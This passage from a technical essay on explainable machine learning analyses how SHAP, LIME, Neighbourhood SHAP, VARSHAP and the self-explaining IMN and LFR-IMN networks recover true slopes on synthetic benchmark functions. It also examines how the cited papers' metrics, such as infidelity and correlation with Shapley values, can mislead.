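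Shimizu and colleagues do not say whether they pooled the features, so their code needs checking before their correlations are compared with the table. Pooling seems more likely, because an irrelevant feature has a true effect of zero at every point and so has no correlation of its own to average. They also report poor correlations on most datasets, which fits the pooled column better, since exact Shapley values would have a correlation of 1 within each relevant feature on at least three of the six. Their published correlation for dataset 5 could also help show which version of the function they simulated, because the pooled correlations for the two versions are 0.83 and 0.07.

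Errors in the forest probably lowered the published correlations further. Random scatter in the slopes would lower them, but flattening every slope by the same factor would not, because correlation does not depend on scale. Sampling error matters much less. If each Shapley value came from averaging 100 random rows, the pooled correlation on dataset 1 would fall only from 0.500 to 0.498.

The low scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the software calculated the Shapley values correctly. The same is true of the results on five real datasets, where the benchmark again scored explanations against slope times value and Shapley values had the lowest correlations of all the methods.

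Enouen and Liu go further and call tests of this kind "ill-posed" for SHAP, because SHAP measures height, not sensitivity. That is fair to the method, but a Shapley value still gives the wrong answer to a user who wants to know what would happen if a feature changed. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give the example of a doctor who wants to know how a change in a patient's blood pressure would affect the predicted outcome. They argue that whoever provides an explanation should state which conclusions it supports, instead of expecting the user to know.

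### From a Shapley value back to a slope

A single Shapley value is not enough to recover the slope. In the tent data, the value is −3 at both $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_1 = 0.9$, where the slopes are 20 and −20.

For a linear function, the Shapley value is the slope times $(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, so dividing it by that difference gives the slope. In dataset 1, where the average of $x_1$ is 0.5, the Shapley value at $x_1 = 0.9$ is 2, and the slope is $2/0.4 = 5$. But the division magnifies errors near the average. If the Shapley value is wrong by 0.1, the slope is wrong by 0.25 at $x_1 = 0.9$ and by 10 at $x_1 = 0.51$. At the average, the Shapley value and the difference are both zero, so the division can't recover the slope.

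*GeoShapley* (Li, 2023) used this division on simulated data from a grid of 2,500 locations. The function was linear in three of its four ordinary features, and the slopes of two of them varied from place to place. Li first added the whole interaction between a feature and the location to that feature's contribution, then divided by the feature's distance from its average. This recovered the slopes exactly when applied to the true function. Li then trained several models on noisy data from the same function. The recovered slopes were noisy and inaccurate for a random forest, better for gradient boosting, and nearly perfect for a support vector machine, a Gaussian process and a neural network.

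The fourth feature in Li's simulation contributed its square, and Li plotted its Shapley values without dividing them. Division fails to recover the slope of curved functions. In the tent data, it gives 7.5 at $x_1 = 0.1$ and −30 at $x_1 = 0.4$, although the slope at both points is 20.

Fitting a line to the Shapley values of many points is more stable than dividing each value by the feature's distance from its average, because points near the average have little influence on the fitted slope. *Can Moran Eigenvectors Improve Machine Learning of Spatial Data?* (2025) takes this approach, regressing the Shapley terms on the feature among nearby locations.

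Lines can also handle curved functions if each covers only a short stretch of the feature. Enouen and Liu point out that for an additive function, the slope of the Shapley curve equals the true slope, since subtracting a constant average does not change the steepness:

$$\frac{\partial \phi_j}{\partial x_j} = g_j'(x_j) = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_j}$$

Shimizu and colleagues could therefore have calculated a slope error for Shapley values by computing the values for many points, plotting them against one feature at a time and fitting local lines to each plot. Each fit involves only one feature, so the other 19 do not reduce the number of nearby points, as they do for LIME. A bandwidth of 0.05 would keep about 18% of the points however many features there are. With exact Shapley values, the normalised slope error would be about 0.2% on the sine and 5% on the tent. Errors in the forest would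 raise both figures, as they did for the methods in the benchmark.

This conversion requires the function to be additive. When features interact, Shapley values split the interaction equally among them, so each feature's curve contains only part of its effect. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of multiplying $d$ independent features that each average zero. Each feature's Shapley value is $1/d$ of the output, so with the other features held fixed, the slope of its Shapley curve is $1/d$ of the true slope.

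Enouen and Liu suggest a check that does not require knowing the true function. The user trains an additive model on the same data and compares its accuracy with that of the model being explained. If the two are about equally accurate, interactions matter little and the Shapley values are generally trustworthy. All six benchmark functions would pass, given an additive model flexible enough to fit the curves. The switching function Syn1 would fail, because the best additive model explains only half the variance in its output.

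## An absolute-value function and a change far from the point

In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) compared their new method with SHAP and LIME on two small problems with known formulas. In one test, SHAP's explanation of a point changed although the function near that point had not. In the other, LIME assigned importance to an irrelevant feature. Both failures occurred on the formula itself and on a neural network trained on data from it, so errors in the fitted model cannot be the main cause.

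### A distant group of patients

The test of SHAP has two features and three groups of simulated patients, with 1,000 in group A and 5,000 each in groups B and C. In one dataset, every patient's output is $x_1 + 0.2x_2$. In the other, group C follows $x_1 - 0.05x_1x_2$, while groups A and B keep the original formula. Gajewski and colleagues explained the prediction at (0, 0), the centre of group A, where the function is the same in both datasets.

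With one formula for everybody, SHAP gave both features positive values. With the new formula for group C, the value of $x_1$ rose and that of $x_2$ became negative, although the slope in $x_2$ at the point was still 0.2. LIME's values were more stable.

A function of one feature is enough to show why this happens. Let $x$ be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the function have a slope of 1 up to 0.5 and a slope of $k$ after that:

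$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 0.5 + k(x - 0.5) & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

At $x = 0.25$ the output is 0.25 and the slope is 1, whatever $k$ is. The average output does depend on $k$:

$$E[f] = \int_0^{0.5} x\,dx + \int_{0.5}^{1} \bigl(0.5 + k(x-0.5)\bigr)\,dx = 0.375 + 0.125k$$

With only one feature, the Shapley value is the whole gap between the prediction and the average:

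$$\phi = 0.25 - (0.375 + 0.125k) = -0.125 - 0.125k$$

It is −0.25 when $k = 1$, zero when $k = -1$, and +0.25 when $k = -3$. The sign changes even though the function below 0.5 is the same for all three values of $k$.

If the slope below 0.5 is $s$ instead of 1, the same calculation gives $\phi = -(s+k)/8$, so the slope at the point counts as much as the slope in the other half of the range. The Shapley value at this point is 0.25 whether the slopes are 1 and then −3 or −3 and then 1. A user who sees only the 0.25 cannot tell whether the output rises or falls there.

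LIME avoids the problem only if its neighbourhood excludes the distant change. I turned binning off for both of the following settings. When samples come from a bell curve of width 0.05 around the point, LIME returns a slope of 1.00 for all three values of $k$. With its default sampling and bandwidth, about 18% of the weight lies above 0.5, and the reported slope drops to 0.64 when $k = -1$ and to 0.29 when $k = -3$. LIME's stability in the patient test must also have depended on its settings and on how far away group C was.

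### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They consider a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves by up to some distance $\delta$, and who sees only that feature's attribution. The theorem covers every complete and linear method, including SHAP. It needs two assumptions:

- The baseline data give some probability to values of the feature more than $\delta$ away from the point.
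- The class of possible models is rich enough. Whatever behaviour the user wants to detect within $\delta$ of the point, the class must contain the functions that behave that way there and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere.

Neural networks with piecewise linear units can satisfy the second assumption at a moderate size. Linear models do not.

Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model in the class has both. In the one-feature example, setting $k = -1 - 8\phi$ gives any chosen Shapley value $\phi$ while the slope at the point stays at 1.

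Suppose the user has a rule that turns an attribution into an answer, "rises" or "falls". Let $p$ be the rule's lowest probability of being right on any rising model, and $q$ its lowest on any falling model. By the theorem, $p + q \le 1$. Tossing a coin reaches this bound with $0.5 + 0.5$, and always answering "rises" reaches it with $1 + 0$, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

This worst-case result proves that the attribution alone guarantees nothing, so a user who relies on it needs further knowledge of the model or the data. It does not prove that SHAP's sign is wrong for most models, or for any particular trained network. Evidence about trained networks has to come from experiments, such as those in which Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP performed close to random guessing.

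Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that if $\delta$ is small enough, the plain gradient can always distinguish a model whose output barely changes from one whose output changes noticeably, while complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing. The gradient also reduces a function to one number per feature, so that reduction alone does not explain why the other methods fail.

They then claim that, for the functions $ax^n - x$ at the point $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the sign is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time on average. The printed statement requires only that the average of $x^n$ in the baseline lie between 1/2 and 1, which is not sufficient. Suppose $n = 2$ and the baseline is the single value 0.8, so that the average of $x^2$ is 0.64. The slope is positive if $a > 0.5$ and the attribution is positive if $a > 0.56$, so the signs differ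 for only 2% of draws. The 25% bound does hold if the feature averages zero in the baseline, as it does after standard preprocessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by querying the model directly. In the one-feature example, outputs at 0.25 and 0.26 are enough to find the slope. A guarantee over a wider range takes more queries. They calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a 5% change in ten features moves the output by more than 1%. The test detects over 90% of the cases where it does, with no false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too steeply.

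### Functions made of many linear pieces

The theorem in *Regional Explanations* gives the exact Shapley values for a different class of functions, those that are linear within each of several boxes that together cover the feature space. It assumes that the features are independent. Each Shapley value is a sum with one term for each box, including the boxes that do not contain the point.

The one-feature example has two boxes. The box from 0 to 0.5, which contains the point, contributes 0.125 to the Shapley value. The other contributes $-0.25 - 0.125k$, so $k$ affects the Shapley value only through the box that does not contain the point.

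*Regional Explanations* concludes that Shapley values can credit a feature that is irrelevant both locally and globally. But its definition of "globally irrelevant" covers any feature that plays no part in the boundaries between boxes, even if the feature has a large coefficient inside some boxes. If a feature plays no part in the boundaries and has a coefficient of zero in every box, the paper's formula gives it a Shapley value of zero. The theorem also requires boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The linear pieces of a neural network usually have slanted sides, so the theorem does not cover the paper's extension of the conclusion to networks.

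The paper's experiments seem to make Shapley values look worse than the theorem implies. One test uses six features spread evenly between −1 and 1, with an output of $x_1 + x_2$ when $x_6$ is at most 0 and $x_3 + x_4$ otherwise. Each method had to pick, from the first five features, the two that were active at a given point. Shapley values were right 41% of the time, LIME 53%, and the paper's own method, R-LOCO, 97%.

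Picking two of the five features at random would score 40%. Exact Shapley values should do much better, because active features get three quarters of their full credit and inactive ones only a quarter, as on Syn1. Ranking the features by the size of their exact Shapley values would find the active ones 80% of the time. The distant formula causes the 20% of misses that remain, but the gap between 80% and 41% must come from how the paper computed or ranked the values.

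### Shapley values with a local reference group

If distant data cause the problem, one remedy is to fill in absent features with values from near the point. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives nearby rows more weight when it averages over absent features. The resulting SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction at the point and the average prediction in the neighbourhood.

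Their main example is a function equal to $2x_2^2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise, with both features drawn from a standard normal distribution. When $x_2 = 2$, the exact Shapley value of $x_1$ is 3.75 for every positive $x_1$ and −3.75 for every negative one. Neighbourhood SHAP instead gives $x_1$ less credit the further the point is from the boundary at $x_1 = 0$. Under a slope score, any credit to $x_1$ would count as an error, as it would for $x_{10}$ in Syn1.

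The user has to choose the width of the neighbourhood. When the width is very large, Neighbourhood SHAP is the same as ordinary SHAP, and as the width shrinks, all the values go to zero. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the values over a range of widths. This requires no extra model queries, since only the weights change.

Gajewski and colleagues' method, VARSHAP, also perturbs the features around the point, but it divides the local variance of the model's output among them. A feature's credit is how much the variance falls when that feature is fixed at its actual value, averaged over the groups of other features that could already be fixed, with the usual Shapley weights. For a linear function with slope $w_j$ and perturbations of standard deviation $b_j$, the credit is $w_j^2b_j^2$.

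Squaring removes the sign of the slope. Gajewski and colleagues did this deliberately, because one of the axioms from which they derive the variance requires the method to treat increases and decreases in output alike. The credit is negative under the formula in their main text but positive under the one in their appendix, so a minus sign doesn't indicate the direction of the effect.

The next table shows the results of these methods on the one-feature example at $x = 0.25$. The local methods use a bell-shaped neighbourhood with a standard deviation of 0.05.

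| | $k = 1$ | $k = -1$ | $k = -3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True slope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average output | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Shapley value | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neighbourhood SHAP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VARSHAP | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| LIME-style slope, without bins | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both remedies remove the effect of $k$, but neither returns the slope. Neighbourhood SHAP still compares the function's value at the point with its average over the neighbourhood. On a straight stretch the two are equal, so the result is zero however steep the line. Dividing VARSHAP's value by $b^2$ and taking the square root gives the size of the slope but not its sign, so slopes of 1 and −1 give the same result.

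VARSHAP's locality also depends on how wide its perturbations are. If they are as wide as the feature's standard deviation, VARSHAP's value in the example drops from 0.083 to 0.049 when $k$ changes from 1 to −1. Gajewski and colleagues tested widths of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 on three real datasets, and the two wider settings had the best average rank. Their metrics measured faithfulness, robustness and simplicity, and none used known slopes.

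Shapley values are meant to compare a prediction with the average over a population, so Gajewski and colleagues go too far in calling SHAP's response to distant changes an inherent flaw. In their test, group C makes up 45% of the patients, so changing its formula can change that average considerably. In the one-feature example, the average output falls from 0.5 to 0 as $k$ goes from 1 to −3. An output of 0.25 is therefore below average when $k = 1$ and above average when $k = −3$, and the Shapley value correctly reflects this.

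Ghalebikesabi and colleagues present Neighbourhood SHAP as a complement to SHAP. They describe a point where the output is above the population average but lower than at all nearby points. SHAP's value is positive there and Neighbourhood SHAP's is negative, and both are correct. A loan applicant needs the comparison with the population to understand why their predicted risk is higher than most people's, and needs slopes to see how to lower it.

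### An irrelevant feature near a kink

The test of LIME uses the output $|x_1 + x_2|$ and a third feature, $x_3$, that has no effect. The function has a kink along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$, with true slopes of (1, 1, 0) on one side and (−1, −1, 0) on the other. At a point near the kink, LIME gave $x_3$ a substantial share of the attribution, even when it queried the exact function. SHAP and VARSHAP gave $x_3$ approximately zero.

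Gajewski and colleagues blame LIME's assumption that the function is locally linear. But a linear model that fits badly does not have to give credit to an unused feature. LIME perturbs each feature independently, so $x_3$ is unrelated to $x_1$, $x_2$ and the output. With unlimited samples and no bins, its coefficient is

$$\hat\beta_3 = \frac{\text{Cov}(z_3,\ |z_1 + z_2|)}{\text{Var}(z_3)} = 0$$

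The shape of the function makes no difference here. Garreau and von Luxburg proved the same for LIME with bins. If a bounded model does not use a feature, that feature's coefficient tends to zero as the number of samples grows. They also checked this on a wine-quality model that did not use six of its features. Over repeated runs, those features' coefficients were zero apart from sampling noise.

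Sampling noise is therefore the most likely reason that $x_3$ gets credit, and the kink adds to that noise. In any finite sample, $x_3$ will by chance correlate slightly with whatever the linear model fails to fit. If the function were linear, the model would fit it exactly and the coefficient of $x_3$ would be zero in every sample, apart from a tiny effect of LIME's penalty on large coefficients. At the kink, the best linear fit is flat and leaves large residuals. For $n$ equally weighted samples from a bell curve centred there, the typical error in the coefficient of $x_3$ is $0.85/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.012 with LIME's default of 5,000 samples.

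That is tiny compared with the true slopes of 1 or −1. But at the kink, the rising and falling sides cancel, so the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ also average zero and consist only of noise, with a typical size of 0.017. A chart of the three coefficients would show $x_3$ with about a quarter of the total, although all three are close to zero.

With LIME's default bins, $x_3$ should stand out much less. If the features are independent and standard normal, the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are about 0.37 in absolute value, because each compares the average output inside a bin with the average outside it. The noise in the coefficient of $x_3$ is about 0.027 with 5,000 samples, and would reach 0.19, about half the size of the other coefficients, with only 100. The published result therefore fits a run without bins, or one with few samples, better than a run with the default settings.

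Repeating the test would show whether noise is the cause. If it is, the coefficient of $x_3$ should change sign from run to run, and four times as many samples should halve its typical size. If the coefficient stayed the same, the cause would have to be something in the software or its settings. Variation between runs is the most frequent criticism of LIME, according to the literature review in *Green LIME* (2025).

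*Regional Explanations* contains a similar case, a switching function in which $x_1$ and $x_3$ have coefficients of zero and so appear in neither formula. The paper reports that LIME gave both features nonzero scores, and takes this as evidence that LIME credits features from the formula not in use. But LIME's expected coefficient for both features is again zero, so the nonzero scores are probably noise.

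The credit to $x_3$ is the smaller problem for anyone who wants slopes. The next table shows what LIME would return at (0.05, 0.05, 0), just on the rising side of the kink, if it used no bins and 5,000 equally weighted samples centred on that point.

| Bandwidth | Slope reported for $x_1$ and $x_2$ (true value 1) | Typical error for $x_3$ | Normalised slope error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.006 | 2% |
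| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.012 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.012 | 89% |

Almost all of the slope error comes from $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose slopes LIME flattens by averaging across the kink. More samples would reduce the noise in $x_3$, but only a narrower neighbourhood would correct the flattening.

SHAP correctly gives $x_3$ a value of zero, but that does not make it a better guide to the slopes. With standard normal features, the average output is 1.13 and the output at this point is 0.1, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ each get a Shapley value of −0.51, although both slopes are 1.

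## Linear, nonlinear and piecewise functions of Gaussian features

The switching functions and the absolute-value function came from teams testing their own methods. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) presents a generator for general use, in a library called *XAI-Bench*. Users can choose a dataset, a model, an explanation method and a metric, and set how strongly the features correlate.

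LFR-IMN, a neural network that outputs its own explanations, was evaluated on these datasets in 2026 with a metric close to the slope error. It scored far better than LIME and SHAP. To judge the size of the gap, we need the zero-explanation score, which we can recover from the published results.

### Five features and three formulas

Each feature has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair of features has the same correlation $\rho$. To produce the output, the generator adds up a separate function of each feature, then shifts and rescales the total so that it also has mean 0 and variance 1. Liu and colleagues give these formulas for five features:

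| Dataset | Output before rescaling | True slopes before rescaling | Sum of squared true slopes after rescaling, $\rho = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$ | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Nonlinear | $\sin x_1 + \lvert x_2 \rvert + x_3^2 + e^{x_4}$ | $\cos x_1$, ±1, $2x_3$, $e^{x_4}$, 0 | 1.74 |
| Piecewise | steps in $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 0 except at the jumps | 0 |

The last column sums over the five features instead of averaging over them, so it is five times the zero-explanation score defined earlier. For the linear formula with uncorrelated features, it is exactly 1, because the squared slopes add up to 30 and the variance of the output before rescaling is also 30. Correlation raises that variance to $30 + 70\rho$, so at $\rho = 0.5$ the rescaled squared slopes add up to 0.46.

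In the nonlinear dataset, the exponential accounts for 57% of the total, and half of that share comes from the 2.3% of points where $x_4$ is above 2. A small test sample can easily contain too few or too many of these points.

The piecewise formula is flat between jumps. For example, $x_1$ contributes −1 when it is negative and 1 otherwise. Scoring explanations against the true slopes would therefore be pointless, because an explanation that assigned zero to every feature would get a perfect score.

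### The original metrics

The library has five metrics, and four of them depend on correlations or on the order of the features.

- Faithfulness replaces one feature at a time with values that are plausible given the other features. It then correlates the absolute changes in output with the numbers in the explanation.
- Monotonicity adds the features in order of their stated importance and checks whether their effects on the output follow the same order.
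- ROAR (remove and retrain) retrains the model after removing the features that the explanation ranks highest.
- GT-Shapley correlates the explanation with the exact Shapley values, which the library can compute because it knows the distribution of the features.
- Infidelity compares the change in output after a random perturbation with the change that the explanation predicts.

Faithfulness and GT-Shapley are correlations, so they ignore the scale of an explanation. For monotonicity, effects should shrink as less important features are added, according to the text, but the printed formula counts the steps where they grow.

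Liu and colleagues compared seven methods on a neural network trained on the nonlinear data with $\rho = 0.5$, and the ranking depended heavily on the metric. The breakDown method had the worst correlation with the exact Shapley values, −0.13, but the best monotonicity, 0.56, compared with 0.53 for random numbers.

L2X, a method that selects the most informative features, had almost no correlation with the exact Shapley values, yet its infidelity (lower is better) was 0.025, about half that of SHAP (0.050) and LIME (0.053). This is probably because Liu and colleagues scaled L2X's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. With five features, the weights average 0.2, and small wrong weights can score better than large ones on a metric based on squared error. A list of zeros might also have scored well, but Liu and colleagues did not test one.

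### From infidelity to squared slope errors

The definition of infidelity comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Let $I$ be a random perturbation of the point $x$, and let $\phi_j$ be the number that the explanation gives to feature $j$. Then

$$\text{infidelity} = E\left[\left(\sum_j I_j\phi_j - \bigl(f(x) - f(x - I)\bigr)\right)^2\right]$$

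For a small perturbation of a smooth model, the first-order approximation gives

$$f(x) - f(x - I) \approx \sum_j I_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

Let $e_j = \phi_j - \partial f/\partial x_j$ be the error in feature $j$. If the perturbations are independent, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the cross terms average zero and

$$\text{infidelity} \approx E\left[\left(\sum_j I_j e_j\right)^2\right] = \sigma^2\sum_j e_j^2$$

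Scaled infidelity, which LFR-IMN's developers introduced, divides this by $\sigma^2$, leaving the sum of the squared slope errors. They describe it as a mean squared error, but the derivation gives a sum, which is five times the mean here because there are five features.

Dividing by a constant cannot change the ranking of the methods or the ratios between their scores. It puts the scores in the same units as squared slopes, so we can compare them with the zero explanation.

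With larger perturbations, even the best explanation has an error, because a straight line cannot match a curve. For $x^2$, the correct slope has a scaled infidelity of $3\sigma^2$, which is 0.03 when $\sigma$ is 0.1 and 3 when $\sigma$ is 1. With jumps, the error grows as the perturbations get smaller. On the exact piecewise formula, the correct slopes of zero would have a scaled infidelity of about $1.04/\sigma$, or about 10 when $\sigma$ is 0.1. The metric makes more sense for a neural network trained on these data, which usually turns the jumps into steep ramps.

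### A network that outputs its own linear model

Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, introduced the IMN, the network that LFR-IMN modifies. An IMN takes a point $x$ and outputs an intercept $w_0(x)$ and a weight $w_j(x)$ for each feature. Its prediction is

$$f(x) = w_0(x) + \sum_j w_j(x)\,x_j$$

The weights are the explanation, so the user doesn't need to run LIME or SHAP afterwards. Kadra and colleagues multiply each weight by its feature's value to get the feature's contribution. They train the model to minimize the prediction error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

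The formula looks linear, but the weights change from point to point, so they need not equal the slopes. Differentiating the prediction gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = w_j(x) + \frac{\partial w_0}{\partial x_j} + \sum_k x_k\,\frac{\partial w_k}{\partial x_j}$$

A weight is a correct slope only if the last two terms cancel. Nothing in an IMN's training makes them cancel. The network could set every weight to zero, put the whole prediction into the intercept, and predict just as well.

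LFR-IMN demonstrated this on data from the function $1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, with a small amount of noise. The true slopes are $1 + x_2$ and $1 + x_1$, and the matching intercept is $1 - x_1x_2$. An IMN built on a multilayer perceptron, a standard neural network, had a test error close to the minimum that the noise allows. But its weights were close to zero and the intercept produced nearly all of the prediction, so a reader of this explanation would conclude that neither feature mattered.

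The penalty on the weights encourages explanations that set weights to zero. At the test point, $x_1 = -0.0951$ and $x_2 = -0.3330$, and the function equals 0.604. The true intercept and slopes are 0.968, 0.667 and 0.905, and their absolute values add up to 2.54. An intercept of 0.604 with two weights of zero gives the same prediction, with a sum of only 0.604. If the penalty covers the intercept as well as the weights, the penalty for any given prediction is smallest when the explanation uses only the intercept, or only the feature with the largest absolute value if that value is above 1.

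LFR stands for Local Fidelity Regularization, a second penalty that pulls the weights towards matching how the output varies locally. The next table shows results at the same test point for networks built on TabResNet, a larger architecture.

| | True function | IMN | LFR-IMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.888 | 0.967 |
| Slope in $x_1$ | 0.667 | 0.488 | 0.567 |
| Slope in $x_2$ | 0.905 | 0.702 | 0.904 |
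| Prediction at the point | 0.604 | 0.608 | 0.612 |
| Mean squared test error | 0.010 (noise only) | 0.044 | 0.024 |

The normalised slope error at this point is 5.8% for IMN and 0.8% for LFR-IMN. IMN's weights are too small here but still informative, so the collapse depends on the architecture. A single point is not enough to estimate the size of the improvement in general.

Kadra and colleagues had tested whether an IMN's weights describe the area around a point. They took two interlocking half-moons of points, one for each class, and used the linear model from each point to classify its neighbours. The models correctly classified 84% of the 10 nearest neighbours and 77% of the 200 nearest. This test could not detect wrong slopes, because a line can separate two classes well while being much too steep or too flat.

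### The scores and the missing baseline

The LFR-IMN paper then trained networks on all three of the benchmark's datasets. It explained an ordinary TabResNet's predictions with LIME, SHAP and a set of random numbers, while IMN and LFR-IMN explained their own predictions.

The zero-explanation score can be recovered from the score of the random numbers. Each random number came from a standard normal distribution and is unrelated to the slope $g_j$ it is supposed to match, so its expected squared error is $1 + g_j^2$. Summing over five features gives 5 plus the score of a list of zeros, for perturbations of any width.

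The score for random numbers on the linear dataset confirms that there were five features. The squared slopes should add up to 1 when the features are uncorrelated, so random numbers should score 6, and their published score is 5.98. Averaging over features would have given about 1.2, and a correlation of 0.5 between features would have given about 5.46.

The next table gives each method's scaled infidelity. The percentages for LIME and SHAP are relative to the recovered score of a list of zeros.

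| Dataset | Random | List of zeros (recovered) | LIME | SHAP | IMN | LFR-IMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.98 | 1.0 | 0.00 (0%) | 0.09 (9%) | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Nonlinear | 6.00 | 1.0 | 0.43 (43%) | 1.61 (161%) | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Piecewise | 8.81 | 3.8 | 3.20 (84%) | 4.38 (115%) | 3.95 | 0.13 |

IMN and LFR-IMN have no percentages because the recovered scores are for the ordinary TabResNet, and the networks in these two methods may have steeper or flatter slopes.

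Every method looks useful compared with random numbers, but SHAP does worse than a list of zeros on the nonlinear data, and LIME does only slightly better than zeros on the piecewise data. SHAP also does worse than zeros on the piecewise data, but that difference could be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals are 4.38 ± 0.86 for SHAP and 3.8 ± 0.72 for zeros. The interval for zeros includes only the uncertainty in the random score.

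LIME's errors are about what its default neighbourhood would produce. Its perfect result on the linear data means that binning was turned off, because binned coefficients are not slopes. With five features and its other default settings, LIME centres its neighbourhood only 26% of the way from the average to the point being explained. This alone would give a normalised error of 49% on the exact nonlinear formula, compared with LIME's 43% on the network. On the piecewise data, a wide neighbourhood averages flat stretches with steep ramps, so LIME gives a moderate slope where the network's own slope is either close to zero or very large.

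For the nonlinear data, the recovered score of 1.0 is well below the true function's 1.74. The network may have flattened the steep part of the exponential, where it had few training rows, or the test sample may have contained few points from that part.

### Ranking metrics hardly separate the methods

The same explanations scored very differently on the ranking metrics. On the nonlinear data, faithfulness was 0.66 for LIME, 0.62 for SHAP and 0.61 for both IMN and LFR-IMN, with margins of error of 0.07 to 0.10. Random numbers scored 0.56. On the linear data, the four methods scored between 0.78 and 0.80, and random numbers scored 0.58. Random numbers had the highest monotonicity score on both the linear and the piecewise data.

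On the piecewise data, the correlation with Shapley values did distinguish some methods. It was 0.34 for IMN and 0.81 for LFR-IMN, so the added penalty also improved this measure. But LIME's correlation was about the same as LFR-IMN's, at 0.82, although LIME's scaled infidelity was 25 times as high.

These metrics cannot show which explanation has the most accurate slopes, because they score contributions. On the linear data, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is its slope $w_j$ times $x_j$. Reversing the sign of every feature reverses the sign of every Shapley value but leaves the slopes unchanged, so the correlation between the two averages exactly zero over all points. A method that reports perfect slopes would therefore score no better than random numbers would. Yet LIME's correlation on the linear data was 0.89, so its slopes must have been converted somehow before this test.

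SHAP's correlation with Shapley values was 0.88 on the linear data but only 0.09 on the nonlinear data. Kadra and colleagues had earlier measured 0.99 and 0.97 with the same architecture and types of data. SHAP estimates Shapley values, so a correlation of 0.09 suggests that the later test compared two different kinds of quantity.

### How SHAP could score 0.09

Raw Shapley values could not have reached 0.09 on the linear data. Because the features have mean 0 and variance 1, the expected error from treating the contribution $w_jx_j$ as a slope is

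$$E\left[(w_jx_j - w_j)^2\right] = w_j^2\,E\left[(x_j - 1)^2\right] = 2w_j^2$$

The squared slopes add up to 1, so the total would be 2, twice the score of a list of zeros. LFR-IMN's developers must have converted SHAP's contributions to something close to slopes.

The most likely conversion is to divide each contribution by the feature's value, as a result proved by Yeh and colleagues suggests. If the perturbations remove random groups of features with the right probabilities, multiplying the explanation with the lowest infidelity by the input gives the Shapley value.

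Li used the same division in GeoShapley. This division magnifies errors when a feature is near its average, so the software may have included a safeguard. If the software returned a slope of zero whenever a feature was within 0.1 of its average, the score would be 0.08, close to the published 0.09. This is only a guess about the code.

Dividing a feature's Shapley value by the feature's value doesn't recover the slope of a curve, just as it doesn't for the tent. This would explain why SHAP did worse than a list of zeros on the nonlinear data. The Shapley value of $x_3$ for the term $x_3^2$ is $x_3^2 - 1$, and dividing by $x_3$ gives $x_3 - 1/x_3$, while the true slope is $2x_3$. At $x_3 = 0.5$ the result is −1.5 instead of 1.

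The choice of conversion may even determine whether LIME or SHAP does better. On the nonlinear data, Kadra and colleagues found an unscaled infidelity of 0.030 for SHAP and 0.071 for LIME, which was hardly better than the 0.075 for random numbers. In 2026 the order was reversed, with LIME far ahead. On the linear data, Kadra and colleagues found the same infidelity, 0.007, for LIME, SHAP and IMN. That tie would be expected if their software scored contributions, but raw Shapley values scored as slopes could not have tied with LIME.

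Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing slopes only with slopes and contributions only with contributions. By that standard, SHAP's scaled infidelity mainly tests the conversion.

### What LFR-IMN's lead is worth

Scaled infidelity scores an explanation against the slope of the fitted model, not the slope of the true function. For a neural network, software can compute that slope directly. Yeh and colleagues proved that as perturbations of single features shrink, the explanation with the lowest infidelity approaches the model's gradient. With small enough perturbations, the plain gradient of the ordinary TabResNet would have scored close to zero on all three datasets, matching or beating LFR-IMN. LIME and SHAP had a harder task because they could only query the network's outputs.

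LFR-IMN's training also pushed its weights towards almost the same quantity that the test measured. A low score shows that the penalty works, but the comparison with LIME and SHAP is uneven. Yeh and colleagues had the same advantage in their experiments, because they designed explanations to minimise infidelity for particular perturbations. They remarked that the low scores were to be expected.

Using different networks matters even more, because a model can improve its score by becoming easier to explain. In the extreme case, ordinary linear regression, the coefficients are exactly the model's slopes, so it would have a scaled infidelity of zero on all three datasets and beat LFR-IMN on two of them. But it could explain at most 41% of the variance of the nonlinear formula and 64% of the piecewise one. A low score is therefore impressive only if the model also predicts well.

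On seven real classification datasets, LFR-IMN had an average AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.808 for IMN, 0.787 for the ordinary TabResNet and 0.829 for boosted trees. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) But on two datasets with hundreds of features, tuning produced a penalty strong enough to noticeably reduce LFR-IMN's accuracy.

The results with other architectures show how much the piecewise score of 0.13 depends on TabResNet.

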